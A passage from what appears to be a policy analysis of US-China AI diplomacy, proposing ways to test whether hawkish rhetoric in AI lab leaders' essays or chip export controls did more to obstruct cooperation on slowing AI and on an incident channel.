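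Chinese responses to the two November essays could change this judgment. Amodei repeated his case against China in his essay, while Altman and Brockman left it out of theirs. If Chinese labs or officials engaged with OpenAI's proposal and dismissed Anthropic's, that would suggest that the language matters. If they ignored both, other obstacles would look more important. The comparison would be imperfect, because OpenAI's proposal is vague and the company has its own history of warning about China.

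The chip bills before Congress in December provide another test. Beijing suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over an arms sale, so if it leaves the AI dialogue soon after Congress tightens chip controls, the policy will be a more likely cause than the rhetoric used to promote it. If the incident channel is working a year later despite new controls, the controls and the rhetoric will have done less damage to narrow cooperation than critics expected.

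Researchers could test the American side directly by showing people the same agreement to slow AI, presented either as restraint between rivals or as protection against a shared danger, and attributed to either a hawk or a dove. Congressional staff would be better subjects than the general public because they are closer to the people who would have to approve such an agreement. The most useful evidence would be records of what advisers told Trump before he rejected pacing in September, including whether they talked about China or about economic growth, but those records may stay closed for decades.
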